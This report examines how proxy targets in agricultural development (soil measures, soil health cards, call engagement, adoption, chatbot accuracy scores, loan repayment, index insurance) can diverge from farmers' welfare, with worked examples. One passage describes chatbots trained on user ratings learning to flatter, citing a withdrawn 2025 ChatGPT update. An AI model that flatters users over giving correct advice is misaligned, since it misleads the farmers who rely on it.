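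Satellite images can miss a decline in soil quality because fertilizer makes crops greener even while the soil gets worse. In Malawi, average greenness rose very slightly between 2001 and 2020, while the estimated response to nitrogen fell. Berazneva and Güereña found that the high-resolution soil maps they tested did not capture differences between plots well, whereas farmers' descriptions of their soil type matched laboratory results reasonably well. Finer maps, such as the one behind iSDA's Virtual Agronomist, may do better.

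A sensible plan for most services is to calculate the nutrient balance for every user each season, and to test acidity and labile carbon on a random sample of plots every two or three years. The balance gives an early warning that the soil tests can confirm or refute. A team that can't agree on a shadow price can still set minimum levels for these measures.

### India's soil health cards

India has tried to improve soil mainly by giving farmers information. Its Soil Health Card scheme, launched in 2015, tests soil for 12 characteristics and prints fertilizer recommendations for each crop. Ghosh and colleagues report that the government has issued about 240 million cards for $200 million, less than a dollar each.

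To keep the price low, officials took one sample for every 2.5 hectares of irrigated land or 10 hectares of rain-fed land, so many smallholders received results from someone else's field. The scheme also left out tests of microbial activity, which were too expensive to run nationwide. In a study in the state of Haryana, some farmers thought the card was about human health.

*Confidence and information usage* (Gars, Fishman and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in Bihar that provides the best evidence on whether such cards change behavior. The trial began before the national scheme and covered 864 households in 48 villages. Researchers tested soil from each farmer's own plot, and trained staff explained the results in person just before wheat planting. This was better service than most cardholders get, yet it had little effect on fertilizer use.

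Farmers most clearly changed their practices when the advice cost little to follow, such as applying fertilizer at a different time or using more of a heavily subsidized product. An early draft of the paper from 2020 reported a 5 to 6 percent increase in urea use. Some farmers' cards did recommend more urea, so the increase wasn't necessarily a mistake, but it would be a poor main result for a scheme meant to correct India's reliance on urea.

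Farmers who ignored the card mostly said they trusted their own judgment, and mentioned cost mainly for the more expensive fertilizers. Those who had been most certain of the right dose before the trial responded least. In *Addressing fertiliser imbalance in India*, interviews with 450 farmers across eight districts suggest that farmers understood the card poorly and had limited trust in its advice. The researchers also found that laboratories lacked the resources to keep their tests reliable, so some of that distrust may have been reasonable.

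Cole and Sharma (2017) found that audio and video guides made the cards much easier for farmers in Gujarat to understand, and later work there found that the cards could change fertilizer use. Gars and colleagues suggest that the Gujarat farmers may have responded because they already knew and trusted the organization that advised them. Assefa and colleagues report that another trial of soil-test advice, in central Malawi, did not lead farmers to buy more fertilizer, but they made more compost and dug in more residue, which may have been more useful for the soil than buying fertilizer.

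Cheap urea also weakens the advice, because even a farmer who believes the card saves little by using one bag less. India's government still promotes testing. In June 2026, the national agricultural research council (ICAR, 2026) was training farmers in Bihar under a nationwide campaign with the slogan "Test Soil Before You Invest."

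## Checking engagement, answer quality and adoption as targets

India's soil health cards show that accurate advice does little good if farmers don't act on it. Phone services run the same risk, so their teams track whether farmers answer, learn something and follow the advice. These are early steps in a chain:

message heard → knowledge → adoption → harvest → income → welfare

Adoption means that a farmer takes up a recommended input or practice. An effect can shrink at each step before it reaches the household. A farmer may hear a message she already knew, learn about something she can't afford, or buy an input that costs more than it returns. A team that targets an early step needs to know how much of a gain at that step usually reaches the household.

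### From answered calls to income in Odisha

The most complete evidence on this chain comes from Ama Krushi, a free voice service that PxD built with the government of Odisha. It makes about 50 advisory calls a season and answers questions that farmers record on a hotline. For *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025), Cole, Goldberg and colleagues recruited 13,675 rice farmers and offered the service to a random half. They then surveyed a group of 5,204 about the 2021 and 2022 seasons. Three of the four authors work for PxD or sit on its board, but the team registered its analysis plan before collecting the follow-up data.

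| Step | Result for farmers offered the service |
|---|---|
| Message heard | Answered 55 percent of calls in the first year, and heard most of the message in 24 percent |
| Knowledge | Up 0.11 standard deviations |
| Adoption | Up 0.05 to 0.11 standard deviations |
| Yield | Up 1.7 percent |
| Harvest | Up 4.1 percent, about 100 kilograms |
| Profit from rice | Up 4.2 percent, with a confidence interval from a loss of $20 to a gain of $29 |
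| Consumption, family work, soil | Not reported |

A rise of 0.1 standard deviations would move a typical farmer from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. In practice, a few percent more farmers replaced old seed, applied zinc or used pesticide.

Harvests rose more than yields did. Farmers who started with low yields planted more land, which accounts for about 60 percent of their extra harvest. The extra land probably took more family labor, which the profit measure leaves out.

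Farmers sold about 35 percent of their harvest, at a median price of 14 rupees a kilogram, while shops charged 29. The extra 100 kilograms of rice are worth about $19 at the farmers' selling price and $39 at the shop price. Precision Development's *Customized Digital Advice Can Help Farmers Reduce Crop Loss* (2025) gives the $39 figure, but the main profit estimate uses the lower price. The shop price is more accurate for a family that would otherwise have bought rice. Even then, $39 is too high if farmers reported the weight of unmilled rice, because milling removes about a third of it.

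The service's clearest benefit was protecting farmers from severe crop losses. In the second year, 21 percent of farmers without the service lost more than half their crop. The service cut that share by about 2 percentage points, or a tenth. Severe losses from pests and disease fell by about a quarter, as did those from bad weather other than floods. Avoiding such a loss matters more to a poor family than an equal gain in a normal year, so the average harvest figure probably understates the benefit.

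The service made almost no difference where the Mahanadi river flooded suddenly in August 2022. In those areas, 45 percent of farmers without the service lost more than half their crop. The team had no advance warning to pass on, and farmers may not have been able to do much anyway.

Engagement, such as answered calls, was a poor guide to where the service helped. In 2021, harvests rose by 9.4 percent in areas where heavy rain had submerged fields. Farmers in areas without bad weather used the service about as much, but the researchers found no significant benefit there.

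Listening time was also misleading. It fell from about 27 minutes in the first season to 16 in the second, partly because the calls were shorter. The harvest gain was probably at least as large in the second year, since it was 3.2 percent in the first and averaged 4.1 percent over both. A team that targeted listening time would still have counted the drop as a failure.

The harvest figures come from farmers' own reports. Satellite estimates showed a small yield gain in the first year and none in the second. The researchers doubt the second-year estimate, because farmers had changed which parts of their plots they planted.

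Ama Krushi costs so little, about $0.20 per farmer served, that even a small benefit can justify it. To estimate its long-run value, Cole and colleagues counted only the benefit to farmers hit by excess rain, about 6 percent of farmers in a typical year. A profit gain of $30 for each of them comes to $1.80 per farmer served, and the researchers put the benefit at about ten times the cost. This estimate excludes any benefits for other crops or during droughts, but it is also uncertain, because the profit gain in rain-hit areas was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing many effects.

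### When a purchase shows a gain for the buyer

Adoption is a step closer to income than listening is, and shops can record it. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combined six randomized trials of text-message programs, with 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. All six programs gave advice on lime, and four also recommended particular fertilizers. The main results came from order records and redeemed discount coupons rather than farmers' own reports.

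The messages multiplied the odds of following the advice by 1.22. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10 farmers in 100 would have followed the advice without the messages, about 12 would with them.

Much of the gain in knowledge did not lead to adoption. The share of farmers who knew that lime treats acidity rose by 8 percentage points, but the share who followed the lime advice rose by only 2. In one Kenyan trial, messages with details about local soil taught farmers more about lime than general messages did, with no detectable difference in purchases. A team that chose between these versions by testing farmers' knowledge would have picked the detailed one for no clear benefit.

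Farmers' reports can also overstate adoption. The estimated effect on lime use was about a fifth larger in surveys than in purchase records. Some farmers may have bought lime elsewhere, but in one trial, 17 percent of those whose answers didn't match the records named a shop that had no lime in stock at the time, compared with 9 percent of other farmers. Ama Krushi's adoption figures are also based on farmers' reports.

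Even a real purchase benefits the buyer only if the extra crop is worth more than the input and the work of applying it. None of the six trials measured yields, so Fabregas and colleagues took the yield response from field experiments. The last row below shows how far the maize price could fall before the profit disappeared.

| | 10 kg of lime | 10 kg of fertilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra maize | 10.3 kg | 24.8 kg |
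| Estimated profit | $2.10 | About $1.60 |
| Price fall that removes the profit | $0.20 per kg | $0.06 to $0.07 per kg |

Ten kilograms of fertilizer cost about $7.40 to buy and apply, so the farmer breaks even when maize is worth about $0.30 a kilogram. At $0.25, the price in the earlier examples, she would lose $1.20, but her purchase would still count as adoption.

Lime is a safer recommendation because it is cheap. In the areas where the programs recommended it, about a third of soil tests showed less acidity than the usual threshold for applying lime, so some buyers may not have needed it. But the messages raised spending on lime by less than a dollar, even among buyers. On test plots run by One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that sells inputs on credit, lime also worked about as well on soils less acidic than the threshold as on more acidic ones.

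Repeat purchases are better evidence that an input paid off, especially if the farmer buys again at full price and without a reminder. In these trials, the effect mostly faded among farmers who went a season without messages but continued among those who received them again. Lime may have disappointed the first group, or they may have forgotten about it.

A good adoption measure should also count a farmer's decision not to buy an input when that is the right choice. Fabregas and colleagues counted a farmer who bought no lime as following the advice if her area didn't need it. A team with a sales target would have a reason to recommend lime everywhere.

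The researchers estimate that a seven-message program covering lime and fertilizer would return up to 46 times its marginal cost at large scale. That is a gain of about $0.32 per farmer from texts that cost less than a cent. The messages are worth sending on these assumptions, but most families would not notice such a small gain.

### How engagement becomes a target

A team can end up selecting for engagement when it compares message versions, lets an algorithm run the comparison or trains a model on users' ratings.

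*Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice* (Kasy and Sautmann, 2021) presents a faster way to find the best of several versions. Before an enrollment drive that covered a million farmers, Precision Development used it to find out which automated calls farmers would respond to, according to GlobalDev. The six versions combined a morning or evening call with a warning a day ahead, a warning an hour ahead, or no warning.

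An ordinary test assigns the same number of farmers to every version throughout. The new method, exploration sampling, works in waves. After each wave, it calculates for each version the probability p that it is the best, then gives it a share of the next wave proportional to p(1 − p). If three versions have probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent, they get 48, 38 and 14 percent of the next calls. A common bandit algorithm would give them 80, 15 and 5 percent. Exploration sampling gives the runner-up more calls because the team still needs to learn whether it is better than the leader.

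Response rate was a fair target in this trial. All six versions asked the same enrollment questions, according to the trial's registry entry, *Adaptive Treatment Assignment for Policy Choice* (2021), so choosing the version with the highest response rate would bring more farmers into the same service. Engagement is a much riskier target when the versions give farmers different advice.

Suppose a team sends each of two pest messages to 100 farmers. The calm version explains how to check the leaves. Fifty farmers listen, and five find pests and spray, which saves them $20 each after costs. The alarming version warns of an outbreak. Sixty farmers listen, six spray for a real pest and save $20 each, and another 12 spray needlessly at a cost of $8 each. Listening rises by a fifth and spraying more than triples, but the total gain falls from $100 to $24. The team would pick the alarming version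 whether its target was listening (engagement) or spraying (adoption), and a better algorithm would lead it to the same choice sooner.

So far, the evidence from farm messages doesn't show that alarm works this way. In Rwanda, Fabregas and colleagues found no consistent difference between messages about avoiding a yield loss and messages about raising yields. A message urging farmers to order immediately did no better than a plain one. But these texts were fairly mild, and the researchers measured purchases rather than attention. In Odisha, more farmers used pesticide in the first year and severe pest losses fell in the second, so the extra spraying may well have been useful.

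A second text raised purchases slightly, and further texts had no significant effect, so a team aiming for purchases would have stopped at two. If it had aimed for the number of messages read, it would have had a reason to keep sending them. The trials found no sign that farmers tired of the messages over two seasons, so the harm from sending too many is still only a prediction.

Training on ratings could teach a chatbot to please its users. A farmer can tell immediately whether an answer is friendly and agrees with her, but she may not learn until harvest whether it was right. If she already plans to spray and the chatbot correctly advises against it, she may give it a thumbs-down. Outside farming, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 because it flattered users too much, and said that a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.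 None of the farm studies described here tested for this effect.

### Counting questions and checking answers

Farmer.Chat, a chatbot from the nonprofit Digital Green, shows how much usage figures leave out. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) reports 8,805 users in Kenya and more than 225,000 queries, or about 26 each. But 35 percent of users asked nearly 80 percent of the questions. Some users were extension agents, or lead farmers who each advise 15 to 30 others, so one query might help many farms or none.

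In February 2024, the team added suggested follow-up questions that users could tap, because many found it hard to phrase their own. These suggestions made up more than 45 percent of interactions in peak periods. The feature probably helped some farmers get a fuller answer. It also made the query count harder to interpret, since tapping a suggestion takes less effort than asking a question and shows less about what the farmer needs.

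Satisfaction figures can miss farmers who tried bad advice and gave up. In the first of two small phone surveys, 16 of 20 users were satisfied or extremely satisfied, but the team called only people who had asked a question in the past month. The team also uses ratings in the app to help decide which content to improve.

By 2026 the app had more than a million users, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*. Ongoing user tests in India and Kenya also check whether its advice is affordable and realistic about labor.

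Digital Green has a stricter test of answer quality called DG-EVAL, which Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*. Experts first correct chatbot answers to common farming questions. A language model splits each corrected answer into single facts, about nine on average, such as the dose of urea for rice or the day to apply it. It then splits a new chatbot answer the same way and compares the two lists. Recall is the share of the experts' facts that the new answer covers, and precision is the share of the new answer's facts that match the experts'. DG-EVAL also checks separately for dangerous contradictions, such as a pesticide dose ten times too high.

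Training a small model on expert-checked facts raised its recall from 26 to 50 percent. Its precision fell from 64 to 53 percent because its fuller answers included more marginal information. Agronomists preferred the trained model's answer in 203 of 308 comparisons. Most of the models tested date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

None of these scores includes profit. If the expert answer recommends 120 kilograms of urea per hectare, a chatbot that repeats this dose gets full credit whatever urea costs. A chatbot that recommends 80 kilograms because the price has doubled loses credit for the match, and the contradiction check may flag its answer as an error. Training on this score would therefore teach a chatbot to ignore prices, unless the experts kept revising their answers. A language model does judge whether the advice is low-cost and practical, among other things,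 but this counts toward a separate style score.

Recall also favors answers that list more practices. Five recommendations may all be correct, but a farmer with $20 needs to know which to follow first. The trained model scored lowest on harvest timing. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to the way the right time to harvest depends on the crop variety, the weather and the market. A fixed list of facts is a poor standard for judging answers that depend on such conditions.

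Checking facts is still essential, because a tenfold overdose of pesticide can ruin a crop and harm the person who sprays it. Accuracy works better as a minimum standard than as the target. A team can reject any answer with a dangerous error, then choose among the rest by comparing the farmer's likely costs and earnings. The developers call for field trials that measure adoption, yields and crop losses.

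### The case for engagement

Advice can't help farmers who never hear it, so a service with an excellent crop model may do less good than one with a mediocre model if few farmers answer its calls.

Engagement is also one of the few outcomes a team can measure precisely enough to guide everyday design. A standard rule of thumb for the size of a trial, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, is:

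farmers per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

At the start of the Odisha trial, average profit from rice was $137, with a standard deviation of about $290. Detecting a 5 percent gain, or $6.85, would take about 29,000 farmers per group. For a single call, detecting a rise in the answer rate from 55 to 58 percent would take only about 4,400 per group, and the phone system already records the data. A team that looked only at profit would learn very little between large trials.

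Falling use can also be an early sign of bad advice. In Odisha, the share of calls answered fell from 55 percent in the first year to 40 percent in the second. In that second year, a later group of farmers in their first main season with the service answered 49 percent, so the season alone doesn't explain the drop. The earlier group may have found the advice unhelpful, or they may have already learned what they needed. Their harvest gains didn't shrink, which fits the second explanation better. To check, a team can phone a sample of farmers who have stopped answering, including those who tried the advice and lost money.

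## Checking repayment as a target in farm credit

A lender has a clearer measure of success than an advice service does, because each borrower either repays on time or doesn't. But repayment is only a rough sign of income, since a farmer may get the money from a good harvest, from selling a cow or from a moneylender, and the lender's records look the same in all three cases.

### From past loans to a cutoff

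A lender trains its credit score on past loans, with repayment as the label. A common model, logistic regression, gives each piece of data about the borrower a weight and adds them up:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of repayment, each x is a fact about the borrower, and the software fits the weights b to past repayments and defaults. More complex models replace the sum but learn from the same label, whether the borrower repaid.

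Banks usually look at credit histories and land titles, which many smallholders lack, so farm lenders use other data. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2020) matched call records to repayment among customers of a South American phone company. Customers in the riskiest fifth by their score were 2.8 times as likely to default as those in the safest fifth. CGIAR's *From satellite images to real-world impact* describes a project in Odisha that uses satellite images to judge farmers by what they grow instead of what they own, which could help sharecroppers borrow. Input dealers can also use a farmer's purchase history. *The $6.8M credit engine hidden inside a Nigerian cassava patch* (Kareem, 2026) reports that UfarmX, a company in Nigeria, scores farmers on its own data so that shops can sell them inputs on credit.

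The lender then chooses a cutoff for p, the predicted probability of repayment. On a $100 loan with $20 interest, it gains $20 if the borrower repays and loses $100 if she pays nothing back. It breaks even when 20p = 100(1 − p), or p ≈ 83 percent, so it lends to applicants who score above that.

Suppose two farmers apply. The last row is the farmer's average gain compared with not borrowing.

| | Borrower X | Borrower Y |
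|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying | 98% | 88% |
| Lender's expected profit | $17.60 | $5.60 |
| Borrower's expected gain | −$20 | +$80 |

Farmer X nearly always repays, but she has to sell livestock to do it. Farmer Y invests the loan in something riskier that usually pays well. A lender with only $100 will choose X. If it has $200, it will lend to both, and X will still lose $20. If each loan also costs $8 to fund and administer, the minimum repayment probability for approval rises to 90 percent and Y gets no loan. A model that predicts repayment more accurately would only make the lender more confident in these choices.

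A repayment score may even favor borrowers like X. Families with goats are likely to repay more often than families without, partly because they can sell the goats, so the model learns to score them higher. But selling a goat to repay a loan doesn't prove that the loan did harm. A family that borrowed for a hospital bill might otherwise have had to sell the goat sooner and at a worse price.

### Loan terms that change repayment and income

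*Does the Classic Microfinance Model Discourage Entrepreneurship Among the Poor?* (Field et al., 2013) reports a conflict between repayment and borrowers' income. Microfinance lenders usually collect the first installment within weeks, which discourages borrowers from investing in anything slow to pay off. The researchers randomly gave some clients of an Indian lender a two-month grace period. Those clients invested more in their businesses, and almost three years later their profits were about 41 percent higher. They were also more than three times as likely to default. A lender that judged the two contracts by repayment would have kept the standard one, even though it left clients poorer on average. These borrowers were women in Kolkata, though, and most ran small businesses rather than farms.

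The two goals don't always conflict. Battaglia, Gulesci and Madestam (*Repayment Flexibility and Risk Taking*, 2024) randomly offered microfinance clients in Bangladesh the option to delay up to two monthly payments. Clients who were offered the option had better business results and defaulted less. The option worked partly as insurance, because a client who knew she could delay a payment in a bad month could take more risk. Here a repayment target would have led the lender to the better contract, provided the lender was willing to test it. The clients in this sample, too, were mostly small business owners, not crop farmers.

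The best evidence on farmers is about the timing of loans. Many Kenyan farmers sell maize right after harvest, when prices are lowest, because they need cash for expenses such as school fees, and then buy maize months later at a much higher price. *Sell Low and Buy High* (Burke, Bergquist and Miguel, 2018) reports an experiment that randomly offered smallholder maize farmers a loan at harvest so that they could store their grain. Over about nine months, the offer raised their revenue by roughly $18 after interest, a return of 29 percent. The results were similar in a second year, but the researchers found no effect on sales or revenue one to two years after the loans ended.

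The loans also changed local prices, which the researchers tracked at 52 market points. Where they offered more loans, farmers stored more grain and the price after harvest rose significantly. The price in the lean season seems to have fallen, though not by a statistically significant amount. With a smaller price gap to exploit, borrowers in these areas earned little more than their neighbors, but those neighbors probably gained from steadier prices without borrowing. An estimated 81 percent of the total benefit in these areas came from such effects on other people. This estimate is imprecise, but it implies that a lender that looked only at its own borrowers would have missed most of the benefit.

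The choice of target affects when a loan should fall due. Harvest is the safest date for the lender, because farmers then have something to sell. Suppose a farmer owes $120 and maize sells for $0.20 a kilogram at harvest and $0.28 six months later. If she has to pay at harvest, she sells 600 kilograms. If she can pay six months later with another $10 in interest, she needs to set aside only about 476 kilograms, assuming that 2.5 percent spoils in storage. The later date leaves her with over 100 kilograms of extra maize, even after she pays for sacks and insecticide. But something could go wrong in those six months, so a lender that targets repayment has good reason to require payment at harvest.

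### High repayment and land sales in Cambodia

Lenders in Cambodia have had high repayment rates, but there have also been many reports of families selling land to pay their debts. Green, Chhom and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Underside of Microfinance* that microfinance lenders treat financial performance as a proxy for social benefit instead of tracking what happens to borrowers.

The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) is the watchdog of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private investment arm. According to its *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC's Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025), loans more than 30 days late made up 5.39 percent of lending at ACLEDA and 3 percent at Amret, two of the country's largest lenders, at the end of 2023. The average microfinance loan had grown from $409 in 2006 to $4,578 in 2023, or from 67 to 188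 percent of annual output per person, though the later figure may include some larger business loans. Lenders took land as collateral for most loans.

Collateral lowers the cutoff. If the lender in the earlier example can recover $90 by selling a defaulter's land, it loses only $10 when she fails to pay. Its break-even repayment chance falls from 83 percent to 33, so it can profitably lend to someone who will probably default.

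Bliss (2022), in *"Micro" Finance in Cambodia*, found this in a German-funded study of 1,388 randomly chosen households. Some lenders relied on land titles and approved loans that the borrower's income clearly couldn't cover. In an "unacceptable number of cases", families sold land to repay on time, partly because a default would have shut them out of further borrowing. Bliss found no evidence that lenders wanted the land itself. Lenders tried hard to avoid court seizures, although the less responsible ones accepted that borrowers would sell land first. He recommends that lenders stop taking land as collateral for loans below $2,000 to $3,000.

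*An impact assessment of microfinance in Cambodia* (2023), which the country's microfinance association commissioned from M-CRIL, concludes that fears of widespread land loss are overstated. The survey covered 3,262 client households, of which about 24 percent had trouble repaying. Nearly 6 percent had sold some land in the previous five years, but few of them blamed debt alone, and 20 percent had bought some. About 13 percent said that borrowing had improved their lives, and 5 percent said that it had made them worse.

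This is useful evidence against the most alarming claims, but the survey used lenders' client lists, so it may have missed families who sold their land, paid off the loan and stopped borrowing. About 2.4 million Cambodians had microloans in early 2019, according to *Collateral Damage* (2019), a report by the Cambodian human rights group LICADHO. If even 1 percent of them sold land because of debt, that would be 24,000 people, and many of their loans would count as successes in a lender's repayment rate.

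M-CRIL found that borrowers in difficulty most often turned to relatives and friends, and then to moneylenders. This fits Green and colleagues' argument that the industry's measures "hide and exacerbate" borrowers' juggling of formal and informal debts, as summarized in The Diplomat's *Cambodian Microfinance's High Repayment Rates Are Built on Misery, Research Finds* (2023).

CAO investigated a complaint that two Cambodian organizations filed in 2022 for 18 borrowers. Fifteen of the 18 said they had earned less since selling farmland or other assets to repay their loans. Ten had taken children out of school to help pay. These borrowers were not a random sample, so their cases don't show how common such outcomes are. CAO says its findings are not a verdict on the whole sector.

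Lenders rejected the accusations. ACLEDA called the complaint "too politicised and baseless", according to The ASEAN Post's *Cambodia's Microloan Sector Under Scrutiny*. Another lender, LOLC, said it had written off more than $4.5 million for 4,600 hardship cases.

CAO concluded in October 2025 that IFC had broken its own policy by failing to protect vulnerable borrowers. In IFC's *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026), managers accepted that the harms were serious but attributed them to systemic gaps rather than to any single loan. They also argued that lending and debt collection fell outside the policy. In June 2026 IFC (2026) announced that its board had found no breach but had approved a plan to help the 18 borrowers, for example by restructuring their loans, and to support a financial ombudsman in Cambodia.

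Human Rights Watch (2026) criticized the plan for offering no compensation or return of land, and reported that CAO's director general resigned the day after the announcement. The World Bank plans to merge CAO with two other complaint bodies, according to Accountability Counsel's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026). Daniel Rozas, who took part in some of these events, writes in *Is the World Bank to Blame for the Cambodian Microfinance Crisis?* (2026) that the board didn't call the findings wrong but "simply found them irrelevant". The official dispute was mostly about whether IFC's policy covers harm to borrowers, so its outcome is little evidence of how many families lost land.

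### The case for repayment

A lender that isn't repaid soon stops lending. If 75 percent of borrowers repay $120 on each $100 loan and the rest pay nothing, the loan fund shrinks by 10 percent each season and loses 41 percent of its value after five. Farm lenders face this risk. Almost none of the Crop2Cash clients whom Ambler and colleagues studied repaid in full on time.

High repayment also makes loans cheaper for everyone. Ignoring other costs, a lender has to charge $13.64 interest on $100 to break even if 88 percent of borrowers repay, but only $2.04 if 98 percent do. Lending to Y instead of X therefore costs the lender money, which other borrowers may end up paying through higher interest.

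When lending collapses, people who never defaulted suffer too. In 2010, after rapid growth in lending led to widespread over-indebtedness and reports of suicides, the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh halted most microfinance. Lenders with many loans there had less money to lend in other states. Breza and Kinnan (2021), in *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit*, found that wages and household consumption fell in the districts that lost credit as a result. These findings are a good argument for protecting repayment, but also for noticing over-indebtedness before it leads to a wave of defaults.

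Default can also hurt the borrower, depending on what she stands to lose. Suppose Y's expected gain of $80 leaves out the consequences of default, and her risk of default is 12 percent. If default would cost her $200 in lost access to credit, her expected gain falls to $56, and the loan is still good for her. If she would instead lose a $700 plot pledged as collateral, the gain becomes an expected loss of $4, which makes the loan slightly bad for her.

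These arguments support a minimum repayment rate that keeps the lender in business, but they don't justify ranking applicants by repayment alone once the lender has covered its costs.

### Scoring the borrower's benefit as well

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, study a rule that gives each person two scores, one for profit and one for welfare. Applied to loans, the lender approves an applicant if:

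(1 − α) × expected profit + α × expected benefit to the borrower ≥ 0

The weight α runs from 0, where only profit counts, to 1, where only the borrower's benefit counts. If the lender can afford only one loan, Y ranks above X once α exceeds 0.11.

Adding borrower Z shows the whole trade-off. She has an 80 percent chance of repaying and gains $60, while the lender expects to lose $4 on her.

| Weight on borrower benefit (α) | Approved | Lender's profit | Borrowers' total gain |
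|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | X and Y | $23.20 | $60 |
| 6% to 47% | X, Y and Z | $19.20 | $120 |
| Above 47% | Y and Z | $1.60 | $140 |

Each row is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other choice of borrowers would do better on one measure without doing worse on the other. The first step up in α costs the lender $4 and gains borrowers $60, while the next costs $17.60 and gains them only $20. Rolf and colleagues prove that these diminishing returns hold in general, so a lender that has considered only profit can often help borrowers a lot at little cost. If each loan costs $5 to administer, though, the lender loses $8.40 in the last row, which a donor would have to cover.

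The benefit of a loan is hard to estimate because a lender sees whether each borrower repays, but never how the same borrower would have fared without the loan. To learn which kinds of applicants gain from loans, the lender would have to decide some applications at random and later survey both the approved and the rejected applicants. The resulting estimates would be much noisier than a repayment score.

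Noise makes extreme estimates less believable. Suppose applicants gain $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $40, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $80. If both follow bell curves, the best guess keeps only a fifth of each estimate's distance from the average:

best guess = 10 + 0.2 × (estimate − 10)

The estimate for Y falls from $80 to $24, and the estimate for X changes from a $20 loss to a $4 gain. The lender can no longer tell that the loan harms X, and Y ranks above X only if α exceeds 37.5 percent.

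A lender that skips this correction can do worse than one that ignores welfare. Rolf and colleagues tested the method on data about abalone, a shellfish, where the aim was to harvest valuable animals while sparing young ones. The combined scores gave a useful trade-off with 33 training examples, but with only 16, the welfare scores were so poor that giving them any weight lowered welfare. In simulations, noise did more damage when profit and welfare tended to conflict, as they do for X and Y. The researchers also used data on YouTube videos but did not test the method on farm loans, so its value there is unproven.

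A lender without good welfare estimates can start by asking a sample of borrowers where they got the money to repay. If many sold land or breeding animals, or took out new loans to pay off old ones, repayment may have become a poor proxy for borrowers' welfare.

### When the lender also gives the advice

Some companies, such as Crop2Cash, both arrange loans for farmers and advise them. This can work well because a lender loses money when crops fail, which gives it a reason to offer sound advice on pests or planting dates. But an adviser that works for a lender is likely to inherit the lender's goal, and that goal affects how much the farmer borrows, what she grows and when she sells.

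In the example maize field from the discussion of yield targets, the most profitable dose was 50 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare when nitrogen cost $2.50 a kilogram. If the farmer buys it on credit at 20 percent interest, each kilogram costs her $3, and the most profitable dose falls to 40 kilograms per hectare.

| Nitrogen bought on credit | Harvest value | Debt with interest | Left for the farmer | Interest earned by the lender |
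|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250 | $0 | $250 | $0 |
| 40 kg | $410 | $120 | $290 | $20 |
| 100 kg | $500 | $300 | $200 | $50 |

A lender that aims for interest income would rather the farmer bought 100 kilograms of fertilizer. She can repay out of a normal harvest, so the loan looks like a success, but she ends up $50 poorer than if she had used none. If drought halves the harvest, she owes $50 more than her maize is worth.

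A lender that aims for the highest repayment rate might make the opposite mistake and recommend too little fertilizer, or a safe crop that earns less. For a family with no savings, that caution may be welcome. The lender would also have a reason to tell farmers to sell at harvest, even though the Kenyan trial suggests that many would do better storing their grain.

A team can test for this bias by entering the same farm into the system twice, once with cash to spend and once with a loan on offer. The recommended dose of fertilizer should be lower with the loan, because interest makes the fertilizer more expensive. If the dose is higher even though the farmer had enough cash for her best dose, the advice probably favors the lender.

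## Testing an index insurance contract before it is sold

A farmer who buys fertilizer on credit can end a drought season owing more than her crop is worth. Insurance could cover that debt, but only if it pays in the seasons when her crop fails. Index insurance sometimes doesn't, and a poor contract can leave a family worse off than it would be without insurance. The farmer can't tell from the policy whether the contract is a poor one, but a team can find out by calculating what it would have paid in past seasons.

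### How the contract works

The insurer first chooses an index, such as the rainfall at the nearest weather station during the 30 days around flowering. It then sets a trigger, the level at which the policy starts to pay, and an exit, the level at which it pays the maximum. With a trigger of 100 millimeters, an exit of 40 and a maximum of $400, the payout schedule is:

payout = $400 × (100 − rainfall) ÷ (100 − 40), but never below zero or above $400

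If 70 millimeters fall, every policyholder near that station gets $200. To set the premium, the insurer applies the payout schedule to past rainfall, calculates the average payout and adds a margin for its costs and profit. If the average payout is $80 and the premium is $100, the expected loss ratio (payouts divided by premiums) is 80 percent.

Index insurance pays out according to a measurement that farmers can't influence, such as rainfall. One reading settles every claim in the area, so nobody inspects the farm. A visit to a remote half-hectare plot can easily cost more than the premium. Insurance against a farm's own losses also gives the farmer less reason to weed, and it attracts the people with the riskiest land. Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, lists these problems among the reasons that traditional crop insurance was too expensive to last.

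The drawback of index insurance is basis risk, which has several sources. One is distance, since rain can fall on the weather station and miss the farm. An index averaged over a large area can also miss a local drought. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, ActionAid, 2017) reports that Malawi's government once held drought cover based on a national average, which never paid out despite droughts because enough rain always fell elsewhere in the country.

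A policy can also cover the wrong peril. More weather stations would help a rainfall policy pay out for droughts, but even with a perfect gauge on the farm, it would pay nothing for a crop that caterpillars ate. *How to Measure if Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection* (Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo, 2016) therefore measures a contract's coverage of losses from the peril it names separately from its coverage of all crop losses.

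The crop model may be wrong. For example, a model that uses only total rainfall can miss a dry spell at flowering that ruined the maize. The data may also be wrong because of a broken gauge, an inaccurate satellite estimate or faulty yield records.

### A worked contract that does harm

*Minimum Quality Standards for Agricultural Index Insurance* (Carter, 2018) describes a household that earns $1,000 in 80 percent of years and $250 in the rest. The household can buy a policy that pays $400 in bad years. The calculations below assume a premium of $100 and the sharply curved utility function −1/c.

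Suppose the index misses half of the bad years and pays by mistake in an equal number of good ones.

| Type of year | Share of years | Income without insurance | Income with insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, no payout | 70% | $1,000 | $900 |
| Good, payout by mistake | 10% | $1,000 | $1,300 |
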